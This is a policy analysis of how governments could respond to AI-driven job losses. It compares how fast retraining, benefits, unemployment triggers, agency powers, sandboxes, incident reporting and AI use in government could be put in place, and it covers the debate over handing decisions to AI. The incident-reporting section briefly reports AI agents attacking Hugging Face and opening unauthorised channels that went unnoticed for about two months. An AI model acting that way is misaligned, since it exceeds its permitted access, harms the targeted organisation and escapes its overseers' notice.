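The table assumes that AI eventually displaces 20 percent of workers and that legislators can agree on each measure. "In time" means a government could begin when AI had reached 10 percent of its eventual use. "Only if prepared" means the necessary laws, staff and computer systems would have to exist by then.

| Measure | Gradual (30 years) | Compressed (10 years) | Fast (3 years) |
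|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year retraining, as in Trade Adjustment Assistance | In time: people can finish and use their skills for years | Only if prepared: many need to start before job losses peak in year five | Not at all: courses would end after the peak |
| Short courses for particular industries | In time: good programmes can grow slowly | Only if prepared: they are small and hard to copy | Only if prepared: they could place some people in jobs AI cannot do |
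| Wage insurance | In time: it needs little more than a law and wage records | In time: it can start within months | Only if prepared: job losses peak after 18 months, and it works only while firms are hiring |
| Unemployment insurance with automatic extensions | In time: few people would wait long for work | In time: existing offices could handle the claims | Only if prepared: states need better software and benefits that last longer than a year |
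| Short-time work | Not at all: no temporary subsidy lasts long enough | Only if prepared: it could support retraining within a firm | Only if prepared: an existing scheme could spread out layoffs |
| New school and college courses | In time: they could reach most of the workforce | Only if prepared: starting late would reach 10 percent | Not at all: nobody would graduate in time |
| Easier licensing | In time: legislators can review each occupation | In time: rules can change within a year or two | Only if prepared: officials must already know which rules are safe to drop |
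| Regular payments to everyone | In time: taxes can rise with AI's output | In time: there are several years to pass a tax law | Only if prepared: one payment takes weeks, but permanent ones need lasting funding |
| Shares in capital | In time: a fund can grow for decades | Only if prepared: a new fund pays little at first | Only if prepared: the fund must own shares before AI raises their price |

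Alaska created its Permanent Fund in 1976 and paid the first dividend six years later. In a fast transition, a fund that took that long would make its first payment three years after AI had reached 90 percent of its eventual use.

### Laws and proposals in 2026

The measures already in force are modest. A 2025 American law opened federal Pell grants, which help poorer students pay for college, to courses of 8 to 15 weeks from July 2026. It also gives every American child born from 2025 to 2028 an investment account with $1,000. This is a small share in capital, but the oldest will not turn 18 until 2043. In January 2026 the British government expanded a programme to teach 10 million workers to use AI by 2030. The courses are short, and teaching people to use AI is much easier than preparing them for another occupation.

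Congress has more ambitious bills before it, including Wyden's. Senator Mark Warner introduced one to create a National Workforce Transition Fund, which would pay for individual training accounts and help employers move staff into new roles. Temporary tax changes for AI data centres would fund it for five years. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax the output of AI models and, if AI caused mass unemployment, spend the revenue on jobs in construction and care. Representative Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution for a federal job guarantee at $25 an hour or more, according to *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (Main Street Independent, 2026).

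Other bills would mainly collect information. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs in the year to March 2026, most of them about better data or support for training. It questions whether anyone can reliably tell which layoffs AI has caused. Automatic unemployment benefits avoid this problem because they depend only on how many people are out of work. Bills that Congress has not passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

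AI companies have published proposals too. In October 2025 Anthropic suggested training grants for almost any speed of change, taxes on computing or AI output if disruption was moderate, and national funds with shares in AI if disruption was rapid. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in AI's growth. Both are suggestions to governments, and neither commits the company to contribute its own shares or profits.

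## Legal and institutional measures that could keep pace

Most workforce measures require a new law, which can take years to pass. Legislatures can do part of this work in advance by writing laws broad enough to cover future technology and letting officials change the details later. Governments have used such laws for decades in fields from workplace safety to air travel, so their strengths and weaknesses are fairly well known.

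### Duties that need no new statute

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 began to replace many detailed factory rules with a general duty on employers to protect their staff as far as is reasonably practicable, whatever machines they use. Parliament did not have to amend the Act when warehouses brought in robots decades later. Fatal accidents to employees fell from 651 in 1974 to roughly a hundred a year in the 2010s, although part of the fall came from the decline of mining and heavy industry.

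A general duty on companies that build or use AI could cover systems that appear years after it becomes law. But companies may not know what the duty requires until regulators or courts explain it.

Liability law is similarly broad, since people harmed by a product can often sue without waiting for a new statute. It may make companies more careful from the start, but courts are slow. Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury (2026), in *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, point out that juries returned landmark verdicts against Meta and YouTube only in 2026. YouTube opened in 2005, and at that pace most lawsuits over a fast AI transition would end long after the transition did.

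Existing law also protects only the interests that legislators had in mind. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) cites a 2024 study of how American social media platforms handled deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos. Platforms removed deepfakes reported as copyright breaches but left up those reported as privacy breaches, because specific laws covered only copyright complaints.

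### Rules that officials can change

A legislature can let an expert agency write rules within limits. Since 1984 American law has allowed the attorney general to ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' notice. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole family of chemicals related to fentanyl, because illegal manufacturers kept altering the molecule to get around bans on single versions. Fewer new versions appeared afterwards. But deaths kept rising, because most involved ordinary fentanyl, which the law already covered.

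Other agencies are much slower. Congressional auditors found that the American workplace safety agency took more than seven years, on average, to issue a standard between 1981 and 2010. The agency had to show that each standard was feasible, hold hearings and prepare for lawsuits. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, so Congress now has more reason to spell out an agency's powers.

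AI rules need frequent changes because they often depend on rough measures. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says regulators like such measures because they are easy to administer and companies can predict the result, but it recommends keeping the thresholds changeable. Better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that developers can also stay below the limit by adapting a smaller model or by giving a model more computing power when people use it. The European Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, but its staff must first notice that the threshold no longer works.

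Legislators who act in a hurry can set their rules to expire. Congress passed the Patriot Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to lapse at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two became the legal basis for collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this only in 2013, and Congress ended the bulk collection when the provision came up for renewal in 2015. The expiry date forced Congress to decide whether to renew the provision, but Congress improved the law only once people knew what the government was doing.

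A review set for a fixed date may come too late if AI advances quickly. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests starting a review when tests show a specified ability, when a company begins using AI for a new high-stakes task, or when incident reports show a worrying pattern.

### Trials and incident reports

Regulators can also let companies try a product under supervision before general rules exist. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first "regulatory sandbox" in 2016, temporarily relaxing some requirements for the firms it admitted. By the early 2020s more than 70 jurisdictions had sandboxes, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms in the British sandbox went on to raise about 15 percent more capital, but this doesn't show that customers were safer or that regulators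 wrote better rules.

Sandboxes also need a lot of staff. The British regulator accepted only 24 of the first 69 applicants, so a sandbox could examine a sample of AI products but not an entire market. *MARLA* (2026) describes a second route under the AI Act, which lets companies test some systems in real conditions outside a sandbox if they have an approved plan.

Regulators depend on incident reports to learn about harm that trials miss. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA. Those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The system has received more than two million reports, and warnings based on them have led to changes in procedures and equipment. Flying became far safer over the same decades, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

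AI reporting rules are less developed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 27 provisions in operation, with deadlines too different to compare. Some countries rely on channels built for other purposes, so an AI system could cause severe harm without anyone having to report it if there was no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment. India's guidelines follow the aviation model by keeping reports to its national AI incident database separate from penalties. South Korea's guidance for financial firms treats even a concern that an incident may occur as a reason to report.

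Even a strict reporting deadline does not help until someone notices the incident. Torreggiani and colleagues report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face first opened unauthorised channels in May 2026, and that OpenAI detected this only in mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the breach. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of detection, regulators would still have learned of the channels about two months after they opened.

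### A trigger from measurement to payment

A law can start a measure automatically when a published figure crosses a set level. The American programme that has extended unemployment benefits this way since 1970 has a mixed record. Anthropic (2026) notes in its *Economic Policy Framework* that the triggers can activate late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions as well. One cause is that a state usually qualifies only if its unemployment rate is both high and higher than in earlier years. In a long slump the rate stays high without rising, so the extra benefits can stop while people still need them.

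Several AI policy proposals from 2026 use triggers. Anthropic's framework recommends measures such as wage insurance at around 5 percent unemployment and a large expansion of income support at around 10 percent. OpenAI has suggested safety nets that expand at preset thresholds, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. Another proposal, a bill described in Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), would pay for public jobs by taxing AI companies at a rate that rises with unemployment.

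Senator Wyden's bill would extend benefits to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. In the earlier queue example, 20 of every 100 workers lose their jobs evenly over three years and only 2 a year find new ones. If unemployment starts at 4 percent, it rises by about 4.7 points a year and passes 8.5 percent just before the end of the first year.

The benefits would start later than that. Suppose the law uses a three-month average of the unemployment rate, so that one odd month cannot set off the trigger. While unemployment rises steadily, the average runs a month behind. The government surveys households around the middle of each month and publishes the result about three weeks later, so the trigger would fire in roughly the fourteenth month. State offices would then have to update their computer systems, which took some of them months in the pandemic. Someone laid off in the third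 month would use up 26 weeks of benefits in the ninth and then go at least five months without any.

A trigger based on rising unemployment would be faster. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending households money once the three-month average unemployment rate was half a percentage point above its low of the past year. In the example, unemployment would reach that threshold in about the fourth month. But American unemployment passed it in July 2024 and no recession followed, so Congress would have to accept some false alarms in return for speed.

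An unemployment trigger can also be set off by job losses that AI didn't cause, such as those from a banking crisis. This hardly matters for benefits, but it is a problem for restrictions on AI. Anthropic says that at about 10 percent unemployment it would support rules on how fast firms displace workers, if disruption exceeded the economy's ability to adapt. American unemployment reached that level in October 2009, after a financial crisis, and rose well above it in April 2020 because of the pandemic. If a similar crisis triggered restrictions on AI, firms would lose useful tools even though AI hadn't caused the unemployment.

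A trigger can also fail by firing far too late or never. If half the people in the queue stopped looking for work, they would no longer count as unemployed, and the unemployment rate would take about 21 months instead of 12 to reach 8.5 percent. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a slow scenario in which contract work and unstable incomes spread while headline unemployment stays too low to prompt any response.

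Other measures could detect such hardship. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes an "AI Dividend" that would be triggered by a lasting fall in the share of people working or seeking work, by falling wages in affected sectors, or by fast productivity growth without new jobs. But the share of people working or seeking work also falls when a population ages, so the first trigger could go off even if AI had little effect.

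Companies can game a trigger that relies on what they report. Since 2025, New York has asked employers giving notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a reason. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that none said it was in the year after the change. Nationally, the consultancy Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026. Some of those announcements may exaggerate AI's role, and some New York employers may be hiding it. Either way, a trigger based on the state's forms would not have gone off. Under a law that takes effect in July 2027, California will publish quarterly summaries of jobs lost to technology, but these will also depend on what employers report.

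A trigger tied to the national unemployment rate is harder to game because no single company can change the rate much. Politicians can still switch a trigger off. From 2003 Congress postponed automatic cuts to doctors' Medicare fees 17 times, then repealed the formula behind them in 2015. A trigger that pays people is probably less likely to be switched off than one that cuts their income, though an expensive one could also be postponed or repealed.

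These weaknesses are a reason to have two levels of response. A small rise in unemployment could trigger cheap, easily reversed measures, such as a few more weeks of benefits, while only a large and lasting rise would trigger expensive ones. Anthropic also wants a small government unit to track AI through each sector and flag early signs. The unit could notice when a trigger was failing, but it would need the power to make someone act.

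### AI inside government

Governments can also use AI to speed up their own work, and drafting is the easiest part. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates said in 2025 that it expected AI to make lawmaking 70 percent faster. A speedup that large would be hard to achieve in a parliament, where most of the time spent on a law goes to reaching agreement among members.

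The time savings in public consultations are better documented. In 2025 a British government tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in about two hours, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the result. Officials would otherwise have needed weeks or months. However, a campaign group can use AI to write thousands of responses, and a count of themes may then reflect the group's use of AI more than public opinion.

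Completing tasks faster may not make whole departments faster. In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, users of Microsoft's AI assistant reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The business department ran its own trial of the same assistant and found no solid evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive.

Software can help officials decide where to inspect first. Chicago tested a statistical model on two months of restaurant inspections in 2014 and found that inspectors following it would have discovered critical violations about a week sooner. Such a model is trained on past inspections, so it may miss problems that inspectors seldom checked for.

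Deciding people's cases is riskier. In 2006 the US Social Security Administration began testing a model that picks out disability claims staff are very likely to approve. Where the agency first tried it, staff decided the claims it picked in 11 days on average, compared with about three months for ordinary ones. The model is never used to refuse a claim, so if it misses a strong one, the applicant waits as long as everyone else.

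Between 2013 and 2015, a computer system at Michigan's unemployment office accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The system followed fixed rules and did not use modern AI. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the system had decided alone and found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. Where staff had also taken part, 44 percent were still wrong. Human review helped, but much less than it should have. Reviewers need enough time, access to the evidence and real authority to overrule the machine.

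Old computer systems and slow purchasing delay these measures. A parliamentary committee reported in 2025 that about 28 percent of the British central government's computer systems were outdated, and AI cannot easily use the records they hold. A department that takes 18 months to buy an AI system may receive one that is several versions old. If the supplier updates it automatically, the model deciding cases next month may differ from the one officials tested. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing bureaucratic obstacles to advanced AI in government before the need is urgent. That would have to include a quick way to retest updated models.

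### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 leading AI executives argued in public about how far people should let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees believed people would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the argument that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer, insisting on a human driver causes avoidable deaths. Mills quoted Amodei as saying in February that people would want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that in many other cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

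Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had argued in an October lecture that people in the AI industry widely expect machines to take over running society because they think this is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026)).

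Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by it.

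The executives all say, at least in public, that people should stay in charge. The distinction between governing and completing tasks is hardest to apply inside government. Deciding one disability claim is a task, but a system that decided every claim, with nobody able to overrule it, would be governing. Officials could cross that line gradually by approving more of the system's recommendations without reading them. A government could watch for this by recording how often reviewers disagree with the system and by planting known errors in the recommendations they review to see whether they catch them.

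### Delay that protects and delay that is waste

Some legal delay is only waiting, and could be cut without taking away people's chance to change a decision. In the American disability system in 2017, people who appealed against a refusal waited about 600 days on average for a hearing, and judges then approved roughly half of the cases they decided. Some applicants had become sicker by then, but many had been wrongly refused in the first place, and the hearing corrected those mistakes. Most of the wait helped no one, and more judges, or AI that prepared the files, could shorten it without changing the hearing.

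The ratification process can also improve a treaty. Danish voters rejected the EU's Maastricht Treaty in June 1992 and accepted it eleven months later, after Denmark had won exemptions from parts of it, including the single currency. Elections let voters remove a government whose policy has failed, but they come at fixed intervals. A fast AI transition could begin and end between two American presidential elections, while a gradual one would span at least seven.

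People who want to shorten this delay further can argue that it often protects whoever benefits from the status quo. While a regulator hears objections, a company can keep selling the product. Nagar and Eaves warn that institutions that fail to adapt implicitly accept whatever future the old laws produce. If an AI system made fewer mistakes than officials, every extra month of human decisions would leave more people wrongly refused.

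However, people usually discover how many mistakes a system makes through the appeals and hearings that a faster process would drop. Michigan's error rate came to light because people contested its accusations. Even an accurate decision may not be legitimate, since voters are entitled to choose a policy that experts think is inefficient. Amodei, who wants AI to speed up much else, wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Constant emergencies are also a weak reason to skip procedures. Ball (2026), in *The Silent Consensus*, expects much AI policy to be made while several urgent problems overlap, so a general exception for emergencies could become the normal way to govern.

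The case for speed is strongest where a mistake is easy to undo. A government can pay benefits first and check eligibility afterwards, but it should hear people before it imprisons them or takes away their livelihood. Deciding what to do about a dangerous AI system is harder, because both acting and waiting could do permanent damage. In similar emergencies, an American federal judge can already issue an order without hearing the other side, but it normally lapses within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A regulator could have a similar power to suspend an AI system, with a hearing soon afterwards.

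Treaties can allow faster changes and still keep their safeguards. Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on gases it already covers, without each country ratifying the change. They agreed to this procedure when they joined. An AI treaty could use the same procedure to update testing standards, although powerful countries might then refuse to join.

### Which legal measures would arrive in time

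The labels mean the same as in the table of workforce measures, with 10 percent of AI's eventual use as the starting point.

| Measure | Gradual (30 years) | Compressed (10 years) | Fast (3 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duties and liability | In time: courts can work out what the duties mean | In time: a new duty could apply before the halfway point | Only if prepared: most verdicts would still come afterwards |
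| Powers delegated to agencies | In time: even a rule that took seven years would arrive early | Only if prepared: an agency needs experts and a quick procedure | Only if prepared: it must be able to act within weeks |
| Expiry dates and reviews | In time: a review every few years is enough | In time: reviews can be yearly | Only if prepared: events must be able to start a review |
| Supervised trials | In time: regulators can test many products before writing rules | In time: several rounds fit before the halfway point | Only if prepared: about three six-month rounds would fit |
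| Incident reporting | In time: countries can agree on common definitions | In time: a basic system needs a year or two | Only if prepared: trained staff must already be reading the reports |
| Automatic triggers | In time: but slow hardship may never set them off | In time: legislators can correct a faulty trigger | Only if prepared: a high threshold would still fire late |
| AI in government | In time: departments can replace old systems first | Only if prepared: replacing them may take half the transition | Only if prepared: officials must already have tested the tools |
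| New treaties | In time: ratification can take a decade | Only if prepared: negotiators need an agreed draft | Not at all: only a treaty already in force could help |

To prepare for a fast transition, governments should start with whatever would take longest to create in a crisis. An agency needs experienced staff and the power to issue temporary orders. Benefit offices need computers that can extend benefits as soon as a trigger condition is met. A general duty and a confidential reporting channel cost less, and would be worth having even if AI spread slowly. Supervised trials can wait if staff are scarce, since they cover few products at a time.

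### Countries with weak administrations

Many governments could not use these designs as described. A general duty achieves little where courts take a decade to hear a case, and a delegated power requires experts, whom AI companies may pay far more. Anthropic's framework cites an estimate that only 52 percent of the world's people have any social protection, so in many countries an automatic trigger would have no benefit system to expand. Unemployment is also a poor signal where most people work informally, because those who lose work cannot afford to stay unemployed and take worse-paid jobs.

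Nagar and Eaves expect that the faster AI advances and the more it remains concentrated in a few countries, the more institutions around the world will diverge. The United States and China have over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputing performance, while 2.2 billion people are not online. If AI improved slowly and spread widely, governments that started late could copy what had worked elsewhere, as countries that electrified late did. In a fast transition, they might have no tested example to copy in time.

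Smaller states can still borrow some of what they lack. Nagar and Eaves suggest that they join the information-sharing agreements between the American and British AI institutes, or set up laboratories where officials try AI themselves, as France has done. A country could also accept another regulator's safety tests, though those tests may miss problems that arise in its own languages or hospitals.

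Weak administrations sometimes gain the most from new tools. Togo had no complete register of poor households when the pandemic began, so it sent emergency payments by mobile phone and later used machine learning on phone records to choose recipients in rural areas. Emily Aiken and colleagues found that this method missed fewer poor people than paying everyone in the poorest districts would have. A full register would have done better, but Togo could not have built one in time. The method left out people without phones, who needed some other way to apply.
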